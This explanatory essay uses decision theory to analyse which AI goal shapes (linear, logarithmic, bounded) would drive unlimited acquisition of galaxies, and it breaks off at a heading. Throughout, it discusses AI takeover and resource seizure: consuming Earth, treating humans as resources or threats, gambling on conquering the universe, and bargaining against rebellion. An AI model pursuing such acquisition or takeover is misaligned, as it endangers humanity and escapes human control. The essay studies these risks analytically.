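# Which AI Goals Create an Unlimited Demand for Cosmic Resources

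## What it means for an AI to want one more galaxy

An AI has an unlimited demand for cosmic resources if it would still take another star or galaxy no matter how many it already had. The idea comes from the study of risks from advanced AI. A machine far more capable than people might be able to send probes to other galaxies and use the matter there to pursue its goal. Whether it would do so depends on the goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could use every galaxy in reach, while one that wants to win a single game of chess has no obvious use for a second planet. For most other goals, it is harder to tell whether the demand is unlimited.

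The answer matters to people because such an AI could also use the matter that makes up the Earth and everyone on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that even an AI built only to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather resources without limit and remove threats to itself. He added that humans certainly count as resources and might count as threats. Bostrom takes the AI's goal as given and considers what the AI would do. Which goals training is likely to produce is a separate question that is not addressed here.

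### Utility, for a machine that makes paperclips

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. For an AI that wants only paperclips, the simplest rule is to count them, so a future with a million paperclips gets the number 1,000,000. The AI often doesn't know for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the AI picks the action with the highest sum.

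An agent's best choice can depend on the size of the gaps between its utilities, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would give 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it. We can infer how big the gaps are from an agent's attitude to gambles.

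The gambles an AI would accept show how much it values additional galaxies. Suppose it has ten galaxies and can either keep them or accept a gamble that leaves it with twenty if it wins and none if it loses. If its utility is the number of paperclips, and each galaxy makes the same number, it should gamble whenever the chance of winning is above one half. If it refuses even with a 90% chance of winning, the second ten galaxies would add less than a ninth as much utility as the first ten did.

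An AI can want things in this sense without feeling anything, being selfish, or storing a table of numbers. Most decision theorists today read utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, and saying that an AI "wants" paperclips is shorthand for how it chooses. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four standing challenges to it, including the trouble caused by infinite or unbounded value. A real AI might fit the theory badly, but people have argued about AI and cosmic resources in its terms, and it makes their disagreements precise enough to check.

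*Marginal value* is the utility an agent gains from one more unit of something, here usually one galaxy. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that the marginal value of money tends to fall as a person gets richer. His example was a lottery ticket, on sale for 9,000 ducats, with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man has good reason to buy the ticket, but a poor man does not. An AI's marginal value for galaxies may fall in the same way or stay flat forever, and being intelligent doesn't determine which.

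An agent values something *terminally* if it wants the thing for its own sake, and *instrumentally* if it wants it as a means to something else. (Bostrom's word for terminal is "final".) The paperclip maker values paperclips terminally and galaxies instrumentally, so it has no interest in a galaxy that will never yield paperclips. Goals can also mention galaxies directly. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* notes that on some environmentalist views, the best future keeps most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. For an AI with that goal, settling one more galaxy has negative marginal value.

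### What a galaxy yields, and what the yield is worth

Because galaxies are mostly a means, the value of one more depends on two curves, and people often run them together. The *conversion curve* gives the amount of the wanted thing that the AI can make from a given number of galaxies. The *value curve* gives the utility that the AI attaches to a given amount of the wanted thing. If Q(g) is the quantity it can make from g galaxies, and V(q) is the value of a quantity q, then

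U(g) = V(Q(g)),

and the marginal value of the next galaxy is roughly the slope of the value curve multiplied by the slope of the conversion curve:

U′(g) = V′(Q(g)) × Q′(g).

If either slope is zero, the galaxy is worth nothing to the AI, however steep the other slope may be.

For paperclips, the conversion curve is close to a straight line, because the AI can make clips in each galaxy from the matter there and does not care where the clips are. For computation, Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Space gets colder as it expands, so a civilisation could get far more computation from the same energy by waiting. In 500 billion years, the ceiling on computation per unit of energy would be about a trillion times higher than today. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since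 it may never be possible to build hardware that works at such temperatures.

For an AI that wants as many computing steps as possible, anywhere, each galaxy adds about as much as the last. Each can compute on its own after the universe has cooled, when computing takes less energy. An AI that wants a single enormous calculation with one answer at the end can't wait that long to use distant galaxies. They have to send their results before the expansion of space cuts them off, in about 150 billion years, while the universe is still comparatively warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies working to that deadline might do only about as much computing as one galaxy could do alone by waiting. Galaxies beyond the first cluster therefore add almost nothing to the single calculation, and the second AI has little reason to want them, even if both AIs value every computing step equally.

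The value curve can also go flat. An AI that wants only a million paperclips could build vastly more with a second galaxy, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

Whether better technology makes an AI want another galaxy more depends on how the AI values additional resources. Ord notes that stars radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass, so a civilisation that could use black holes this way would get far more energy from each galaxy. An AI that wants unlimited paperclips would then value each further galaxy more than before. An AI that needs only a fixed amount of resources would reach that amount with fewer galaxies and have less use for the next one.

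### Small compared with what?

The size of a utility number has no meaning on its own. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a billion, or adding seven to each, changes none of its choices. So we learn nothing from being told that another galaxy is worth "0.000001" to an AI, or that its marginal value is "tiny", without another value to compare it with.

The value an AI places on one more galaxy is informative only when compared with something else. On a scale where losing everything is 0 and what the AI has now is 1, a galaxy that adds 0.000001 is worth about a one-in-a-million risk of total loss. If the expedition carries a two-in-a-million risk, the AI should stay at home. If it carries no risk and uses no resources, the AI should go for any gain above zero, even one a trillion times smaller.

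A galaxy is free only if getting it involves no sacrifice of any kind. The AI spends no energy on the launch, faces no delay or danger, and gives up no other use of the same material. The last condition is the easiest to forget, and a well-known argument about sunlight depends on it.

### The sunlight argument

Some people who favour fast AI development say that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied with a calculation. Imagine an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth is a disc of radius 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so the gap takes up

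π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sphere around the Sun. Sparing the Earth would cost the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Yudkowsky compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. The share is the same, and Arnault does not send the money.

Yudkowsky's Arnault comparison successfully answers the claim about the big solar system. An agent will decline to spend even a minute fraction of its wealth on something it has no interest in. Arnault could spend $77 on a particular cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky himself says that almost everything depends on "if he wanted to".

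The argument also assumes that at least one AI has a use for *all* the sunlight, rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky calls this premise about the AI's value curve an implicit lemma. An AI whose goal is already complete loses nothing by leaving the gap. He defends the premise with other arguments, about how companies train AI and about the makeup of goals. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to his later book with Nate Soares, gives the shortest version. Most of an AI's preferences might be easy to satisfy, but a single one that is not would be enough for it to want everything that is left. That may well be right about mixed goals, but it does not follow from the size of the Sun.

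Readers of Yudkowsky's post discussed whether an AI that cared about people only a little would spare them. Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one commenter's count, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care about people at least a little. Another commenter answered that such an AI would still not spare people if doing so took more resources than it was willing to give up, and that it would have to give up the Earth's metal and rock as well as the sunlight.

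An AI spares the Earth if it values a living Earth more than what it could do with the extra light and matter. A paperclip maker places no value on a living Earth and could use those resources to make more paperclips, so it takes the sunlight and leaves the Earth dark. An AI whose value curve has almost flattened out would gain almost nothing from the same resources, so even faint concern for people could be enough to spare it. In both cases a slight preference decides the outcome, and how the AI values additional resources determines which preference is stronger.

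### Twenty billion galaxies, and the price of a probe

One galaxy's share of all the galaxies within reach is about nine times smaller than the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, in a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. (His calculation gives 17.5 billion galaxies, and he rounds up because the count is uncertain.) Everything further away is out of reach for good, even at the speed of light, because the space in between is expanding too fast. The galaxies in this sphere make up the *reachable universe*, which Ord calls the affectable universe. It contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and Forethought works with 10²². These limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and could be different if that model is wrong.

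To settle another galaxy, an AI would need self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes. These are small craft that land on an asteroid or planet and use local material to build copies of themselves and much else. Nobody has built one. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes what it would take to launch probes to every galaxy in range if the known laws of physics were the main constraint. In the paper's plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart over 31 years and turn half of it into a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes straight at each target galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, and nearly all of the rest of its mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival.

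| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Swarm output needed | Same, with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands. Lower speeds sharply reduce the total because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance. Ord estimates that probes with a top speed of 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed.

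The swarm's six hours of output, divided among the 762 million galaxies in the fusion plan, comes to less than thirty millionths of a second per galaxy. The paperclip maker also uses material for the probes. The two 15-tonne probes it sends to one galaxy could have become thirty million one-gram paperclips, but the galaxy gives it about 500 billion stars on average.

The assumptions Armstrong and Sandberg trust least in their estimate are the amount of dust between galaxies, since a speck can destroy a probe at such speeds, and the efficiency of the rockets. If there were ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, it would be hard to send probes beyond our own small group of galaxies. The 30-gram replicator is a guess based on what an acorn can do. The 500-tonne version follows a cautious design from 1980, and even that would take only thousands of years to launch, compared with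 billions for the journey. So the resources needed are probably very small, though not zero, by the standards of a civilisation that runs on a whole star.

### Bostrom's claim

Bostrom argued that AIs with very different goals would expand in much the same way, because probes would take few resources to send and because matter and energy are useful for nearly anything. With mature technology, he argued, an AI could turn them into more computing power, longer running time, backups, defences or new minds, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. After the first successful probe, acquiring further resources would take very little effort, so expansion could be worthwhile even for a slight gain. He concluded that an "extremely wide range of possible final goals" would lead to unlimited resource acquisition.

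Bostrom made the claim about a *singleton*, an AI with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. He meant it to cover goals that look modest, such as caring only about the home planet or making exactly 32 paperclips. "Unlimited" here means everything within reach, since the reachable universe is finite. He also listed exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that needs a lot of resources to build probes, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken the galaxies. An AI that suspects other powerful AIs exist faces strategic problems that he thought nobody yet understood.

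The claim is harder to test than it looks. There is no agreed way of counting possible goals, so "extremely wide" could be true of the list of goals one can think up and false of the goals that AIs will really have. It also leans hard on the price. Bostrom's argument needs only a gain above zero, however small, as long as the cost is smaller still. An AI that would gain 10⁻³⁰ from another galaxy, on the scale where everything it has now is worth 1, will take the galaxy if it is free and leave it if the launch brings a 10⁻²⁰ chance of disaster. An AI that counts paperclips would shrug off that same risk. The only way to find out how far the claim holds is to go through the goals by their shape and put the same questions to each:

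1. Is the marginal value of one more galaxy above zero?
2. How fast does it shrink as the AI gets more galaxies?
3. Is it larger than the cost of getting the galaxy, with delay, risk and other uses of the same resources included?

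## Goals without an upper limit: linear and logarithmic

The paperclip maker has a *linear goal*, which means that each additional unit of resources adds the same utility. If R is the number of stars it controls and each star yields the same number of clips, its utility function is U(R) = R. One more average galaxy adds 5 × 10¹¹ to its utility whether the AI already has one galaxy or nineteen billion, so its demand for resources doesn't fall as it gains more of them.

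People can hold linear views too. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. With any linear goal, we can divide the universe into regions, value each one separately and add up the results, because events in Andromeda don't change the value of a paperclip in the Milky Way. Forethought argues that at large scales only linear views have this property, and that it makes them very hard to satisfy. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. An AI that turned the whole galaxy into paperclips without waste would likewise achieve only one 20-billionth of the value it could.

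### Risk neutrality

A linear goal also determines how an AI treats gambles. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. For a linear AI, it equals the average payout, however widely the payouts vary. Economists call such an agent *risk-neutral*.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AIs not to rebel, applies this to a paperclip maker. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. It values the attempt as highly as a guaranteed half of the universe, so no sure offer below half will stop it. An offer above half would turn most of the universe over to paperclips and might soon enable the AI to seize the rest. The AI also might not believe the offer.

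A linear AI also keeps gambling as long as the odds favour it. Say it has one galaxy, and someone keeps offering it double or nothing with a 60% chance of winning. Each round raises its expected holding by a fifth, so it always plays. Winning 34 times in a row would give it 17 billion galaxies, most of what is within reach, but the chance of this is about one in 35 million. After 34 rounds it will almost certainly have no galaxies, even though its expected holding is about 490.

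Philosophers call this kind of preference *fanatical*. Forethought gives the example of choosing between two futures for humanity. One is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, confined to the solar system. The other is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the cosmos, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in stars, and both futures would use each star equally well, the gamble is worth about 10¹⁷ times as much as the utopia. A person who ranks futures this way can still refuse the gamble because they think it is wrong to risk other people's lives. An AI that simply maximises expected utility has no separate rule against taking such risks.

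*Convex goals*, for which each unit of resources is worth more than the one before, lead to even riskier gambles. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum essay, imagines an AI whose utility doubles with every extra unit. An AI that cares only about the size of its reward number might end up like this, since each added bit of memory doubles the largest number it can store. The imagined AI owns everything except one townhouse, where the last human has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI attacks with a one in 80 billion chance of success, because owning slightly more would be worth so much more to it. Readers pointed out that an AI like this would probably have gambled itself into ruin long before it became powerful. One suggested that the human could offer it a better lottery, with a one in 7 billion chance of getting the townhouse, if it promised to shut down after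 losing. So a convex AI wants more galaxies even more than a linear AI does, but it's much less likely to survive long enough to collect them.

### Logarithmic goals

With a *logarithmic goal*, every doubling of resources adds the same utility. The utility function is U(R) = ln R, so the marginal value of one more star is 1/R. An AI with ten stars gains about a tenth of a unit from the next star, and an AI with a billion stars about a billionth. The marginal value keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and total utility has no upper limit.

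This goal would be modest over a few planets, but the reachable universe is large enough to double one's holdings many times. Going from one star to 10²² stars takes about 73 doublings. About 39 of them take the AI from one star to the 5 × 10¹¹ stars of its home galaxy, and the other 34 take it from one galaxy to 20 billion. If we set the utility of one star at zero, about 47% of the value the AI can get lies outside its home galaxy.

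The 47% depends on where we start counting, because a logarithm has no natural zero. If the AI began with a kilogram of matter, it would need about a hundred more doublings to reach one star, and the share outside the home galaxy would fall to about a fifth. The 34 doublings don't depend on the starting point. This AI values going from one galaxy to all of them as much as going from 25 stars to a whole galaxy.

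To the logarithmic AI, a galaxy's value depends on how many it already has. The second galaxy doubles what the AI has, so it adds as much value as the last ten billion combined. The very last one adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ units. Suppose the AI has every galaxy but that one, and the expedition to get it carries a small risk of losing everything except a single star. A linear AI would accept a risk of up to about one in 20 billion, and the logarithmic AI up to about one in a trillion. That makes the logarithmic AI fifty times more careful, which is a small difference given how different the two goals look.

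### The same gamble for both

The two goals come apart when the stakes are the whole universe. Take a gamble with a 50% chance of 10²² stars and a 50% chance of being left with one star. The linear AI averages the payouts, so its certainty equivalent is 5 × 10²¹ stars, or half the universe. The logarithmic AI averages the logarithms:

½ ln(10²²) + ½ ln(1) = ln(10¹¹).

Suppose an AI with a logarithmic goal has one star and is offered an even chance of ending up with about 10²² stars, losing nothing if it fails. It would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 10¹¹ stars, a fifth of one galaxy. Winning would double its stars 73 times, and it values each doubling equally, so half as many guaranteed doublings are just as good.

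The amount the AI keeps if it loses has little effect on the linear AI's answer but a large effect on the logarithmic AI's. If the loser keeps a kilogram of matter instead of a star, the linear AI's answer stays at half the universe, while the logarithmic AI's drops from a fifth of a galaxy to about 24 times the mass of the Earth (counting every star as heavy as the Sun). If the loser keeps nothing, the logarithmic AI's calculation breaks down because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That AI would then turn down a gamble with a one in a billion chance of losing everything, even if it would otherwise win the universe. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) describes this as a "no-bankruptcy condition" built into logarithmic utility.

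No AI could meet that condition, because every real option carries some chance of ending with nothing. Every option would score minus infinity, and the AI could not choose between them. A workable logarithmic goal therefore needs a lower limit on utility. The simplest fix is U(R) = ln(1 + R), which gives zero stars a utility of zero and is almost equal to ln R once the AI has a few dozen stars. With this function, the AI again values the gamble at about 10¹¹ stars, even when losing means having nothing. But the result now depends on the unit of R. If the AI counted galaxies instead of stars, it would value the same gamble at about 140,000 galaxies. So we can't predict much about which bets an AI would take from knowing that its goal is logarithmic, unless we also know the amount of resources at which its utility curve starts to bend.

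### From linear to bounded

The linear and logarithmic functions both belong to a family that economists use for studying risk:

U(R) = (R^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

with the marginal value of one more star equal to R^(−γ). The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly the marginal value falls. At γ = 0 it doesn't fall at all and the goal is linear. Below zero, the marginal value rises and the goal is convex. At γ = ½ utility grows with the square root of resources, an idea that the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed for money in 1728, ten years before Daniel Bernoulli published his logarithm. At γ = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, but as γ gets closer and closer to 1 the function turns into ln R.

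The logarithm, at γ = 1, marks the border between unbounded and bounded goals. When γ is below 1, R^(1−γ) grows without limit as R increases, and so does utility. If γ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the term shrinks towards zero and utility approaches an upper limit of 1/(γ − 1). The marginal value of resources stays above zero in every case.

The table applies the family to the reachable universe, starting from one star. The last column gives the certainty equivalent of the same even gamble between 10²² stars and one star.

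| γ | Shape | Ceiling on utility | Share of value outside the first galaxy | Certainty equivalent (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Convex (square) | None | Practically all | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 0 | Linear | None | All but one part in 20 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | Square root | None | 99.999% | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.9 | Concave | None | 91% | 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | Logarithmic | None | 47% | 10¹¹ |
| 1.1 | Concave | 10 | 6% | 960 |
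| 2 | Concave | 1 | Two parts in a trillion | 2 |

Demand for distant galaxies falls steeply around γ = 1, but it doesn't jump at γ = 1 itself. At γ = 1.01 the function has a ceiling, yet 41% of the value still lies outside the first galaxy. The function U(R) = ln(1 + ln R) has no ceiling but rises more slowly than the logarithm, and only 16% of its value lies outside. Because the reachable universe is finite, an AI's demand for it depends on how steep the curve is between one star and 10²² stars, and the curve's behaviour at infinity is a poor guide to that steepness.

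### Free galaxies, gambles and bargains

If an AI can take another galaxy without risking or giving up anything, it will do so whether its utility rises linearly or logarithmically with the number of galaxies. This is true even if the logarithmic AI already has 19,999,999,999 of them. The shape of the utility curve affects the choice only when the AI has to risk something or give something up.

A logarithmic AI's attitude to a gamble depends on how large the stakes are relative to what it already has. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives a simple test of *risk aversion*, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with a somewhat higher average. A risk-averse AI takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A logarithmic AI does so only if it has less than $80. With exactly $80 it is indifferent, because it values ending up with a certain $120 the same as an even chance of $180 or $80.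 With more than $80, it takes the gamble. When the stakes are small compared with its wealth, the logarithmic curve is nearly straight over that range, so the AI behaves almost like a linear one. This is one reason Forethought prefers to train AIs towards CARA, a bounded function for which the attitude to a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth.

A concave AI gives up the most when it bargains. Suppose a linear AI and a logarithmic AI are equally strong and could fight over the reachable universe, with the loser keeping one star and the winner taking the rest. As we have seen, the fight is worth as much to the linear AI as a guaranteed half of the universe, but only as much to the logarithmic AI as a guaranteed fifth of a galaxy. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives the logarithmic AI one galaxy and the linear AI everything else. The linear AI would get nearly twice what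 it could expect from fighting, and the logarithmic AI would avoid a 50% chance of keeping only one star.

One galaxy is close to the worst deal that the logarithmic AI would accept, and it could hold out for more. John Nash's standard bargaining rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. This gives the logarithmic AI about 2% of the universe, or some 440 million galaxies, which is still far less than the half that its strength might seem to earn it. The one-galaxy deal and the 2% deal both depend on the threat of a fight. If the logarithmic AI already owned half the universe securely, it would not trade that half for one galaxy, because it would lose 33 doublings.

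Two linear AIs of equal strength have less reason to negotiate. Each gets half the universe in expectation whether they fight or split it evenly, so peace saves only what the fight would have destroyed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* finds the same pattern among moral views. If one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the first can have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and both get close to their best possible future. Two groups with different linear views gain little from trading unless the same resources can serve both at once. For example, a society of people who are both blissful and wise might satisfy a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom. The Milky Way deal works because the first group is easily satisfied. Someone with logarithmic values in that group's place would see the deal as giving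 up the 34 doublings that lie outside the galaxy.

A single agent can have both kinds of goal, and as it gets richer it spends a growing share of its resources on the goal whose returns diminish more slowly. For example, an AI might have the utility function 10¹² ln(x) + y, where x is the number of stars it spends on art and y is the number it spends on paperclips. While x is small, an extra star adds much more utility if spent on art. The two uses become equally valuable when x reaches 10¹², about two galaxies' worth, and every star after that goes to paperclips. An observer who watched the AI only in its first galaxy would see only art and could easily conclude that it had no linear goal. Forethought expects something similar of very rich people, who will spend most of their resources on the preferences that are slowest to be satisfied. Those preferences need not be kind. A person could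 want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves.

### The St Petersburg problem

The main theoretical case against goals without a ceiling comes from a game of chance that Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, devised in 1713. His game used a die, and Cramér proposed a simpler one with a coin in 1728. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the version that is now standard. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected payout is

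½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. An agent that values money linearly should pay any finite price for a ticket, even though it has a three-quarters chance of winning $4 or less.

Defenders of linear goals can answer that nobody could provide the larger prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an unlimited bank. If the prizes are galaxies and the bank is limited to the 20 billion in the reachable universe, the ticket is worth only about 35 galaxies to a linear AI. It is still odd to value a ticket that highly when the game yields 32 galaxies or fewer 97% of the time, but it is hardly a paradox.

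However, an AI may not be certain that the bank is finite. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have called the paradox contagious, because if the AI gives any probability above zero to the idea that someone can pay every prize, the expected value is infinite again. An AI could have similar doubts about physics. A linear AI might care more about a one in a trillion chance that the standard model of cosmology is wrong, and that far more resources are available, than about all the galaxies it can see.

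Infinite expected value causes worse problems than overpaying. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a linear agent, Lin, who owns a ticket for the game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to an identical game with a different coin. The ride to the stranger's house costs $50. The tickets are equally good and she would come out $50 ahead, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin has already been flipped and that the ticket will pay $16. Her own coin hasn't been flipped, so her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by swapping. She keeps her ticket and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket paid, so she could have known from the start that the trip would be a waste.

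Lin breaks the natural rule that you should prefer one option to another if you would prefer it after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer turned out to be. The rule is part of ordinary decision theory for questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it apply equally well to questions with infinitely many.

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function solves the original problem. It gives the ticket an expected utility of only 2 ln 2, as *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) shows, so an agent with no other wealth values the ticket at $4. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the paradox back. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry sets the prizes at $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on, with the exponent doubling each time.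 The base-10 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same as the payouts of the original game, so the expected utility is infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, since there is always a prize large enough to double the utility of the previous one.

If the prizes in Menger's game are stars, the fifth prize is 10³² stars, ten billion times as many as the reachable universe contains. If prizes are capped at 10²² stars, an AI with logarithmic utility, set to zero at one star, would value a ticket at about 240,000 stars, less than a millionth of a galaxy. So a logarithmic goal causes problems only if the AI takes seriously the possibility of far more resources than the known universe contains.

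Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger's argument fails even on its own terms because it leaves out the price of the ticket. As the price approaches everything the player owns, the loss of logarithmic utility from paying it also becomes infinite, so under Bernoulli's calculation the player never pays his whole fortune. Menger also overlooked how generous his game was. Even its smallest prize was more than six times the player's wealth, so a sane person could well stake everything on it. Peters is right that a logarithmic agent refuses any price that could leave it bankrupt. But at lower prices the expected utility is still infinite, and a logarithmic agent that owned a Menger ticket could be persuaded to take Lin's pointless trip.

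*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that the same problem arises for an idealised AI that gives at least a little probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Longer programs get lower probabilities, which fall at a rate a computer could calculate. But the largest finite number that a program of a given length can produce grows with that length faster than any computer could calculate. If the AI's utility has no upper limit, some of these unlikely environments therefore offer so much utility that their probability multiplied by their utility is at least 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so the sum of these products never settles on a finite value. The expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined, and the AI has no way to choose between plans. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the logarithm of such a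 fast-growing number still grows faster than any computer could calculate.

De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proved a sharper result in a simpler setting, where a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The 2009 proof covers goals about what the AI perceives, so it does not strictly apply to the paperclip maker, which cares about the clips themselves. De Blanc also lists other ways to avoid the problem, such as having the AI consider a narrower range of environments, but suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

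The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise concluded that any rational agent's utility must be bounded, and held that the usual axioms of decision theory guarantee it. The main reply is that we can change the axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. An agent that sees infinite value in a St Petersburg ticket has a reason to reject continuity. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* offers altered axioms that allow unlimited utility and treat games of infinite value as a separate class, much as mathematicians do with functions whose integral is infinite.

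Another way to keep an unlimited goal is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and does not worry about it. A rule like this would stop a linear AI from paying a fortune for a coin game. But it is hard to state without absurdity, because every particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than one in 10,000, and one of them always comes up.

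Putting an upper limit on utility also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It may be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may be timid, and sometimes recommend passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may violate the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A linear goal makes an agent reckless and a bounded goal makes it timid. Since both lead to strange choices, the St Petersburg problem can't show that a sensible agent must have a bounded goal.

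The case for a ceiling on utility, even if correct, implies very little about an AI's demand for galaxies, because it doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be. Suppose an AI values every star equally up to 10⁴⁰ stars and gains nothing after that. It would give up only about 134 stars for a St Petersburg ticket with prizes in stars. But the reachable universe contains 10²² stars, so this AI would never get near its ceiling, and it would want the last galaxy exactly as much as the paperclip maker does.

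## Goals with an upper limit

If an AI could get near the upper limit on its utility using the resources of the reachable universe, the value of another galaxy depends on how utility approaches that limit. Under a *capped goal*, utility stops rising at a finite amount of resources, after which more galaxies add nothing. An *asymptotic goal* gives some utility for every additional galaxy, because utility keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches.

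### Zero and almost zero

An AI might want only ten galaxies full of paperclips, so that each of the first ten adds 0.1 to its utility and an eleventh adds 0. If it already has eleven, the matter in a probe is also worth nothing to it, so it is indifferent between launching the probe and not launching it. Expected utility theory doesn't determine which it chooses. A one in a trillion risk to the first ten galaxies would be enough to stop it from launching, and so would the slightest concern for anyone the probe might harm. Doubt about whether the ten galaxies are full, or a need to defend them, could lead it to launch.

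The standard example of an asymptotic goal is

u(R) = 1 − e^(−R),

where R is the number of galaxies. The first galaxy takes utility from 0 to 0.63 and the second adds 0.23. Each one after that adds about 37% as much as the one before. By the hundredth, the gain is down to 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but it never reaches zero. An AI with this goal would take a free galaxy however many it had, so by the definition at the start it has an unlimited demand for them.

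Not every asymptotic goal flattens so quickly. The function R/(1 + R) also rises towards 1 without reaching it, but far more slowly:

| Goal (all with a ceiling of 1) | 2nd galaxy adds | 10th adds | 100th adds | 20-billionth adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at ten galaxies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − e^(−R) | 0.23 | 0.00008 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | less than 10^(−8,000,000,000) |
| R/(1 + R) | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

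Two goals with the same upper limit can lead an AI to accept very different risks if they approach that limit at different speeds. Suppose an AI has a hundred galaxies and can gamble them for a chance to win all the others. If its utility is R/(1 + R), where R is the number of galaxies it has, it will accept a risk of up to about 1% of losing everything, but if its utility is 1 − e^(−R), it will accept a risk of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

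An AI with an asymptotic goal gets less value from each additional unit of matter as it approaches its upper limit. This doesn't make it less willing to use matter for a probe to a galaxy, because the matter in the probe loses value along with the matter in the galaxy, and the galaxy holds vastly more of it.

### Whether 10⁻⁴⁴ can affect a decision

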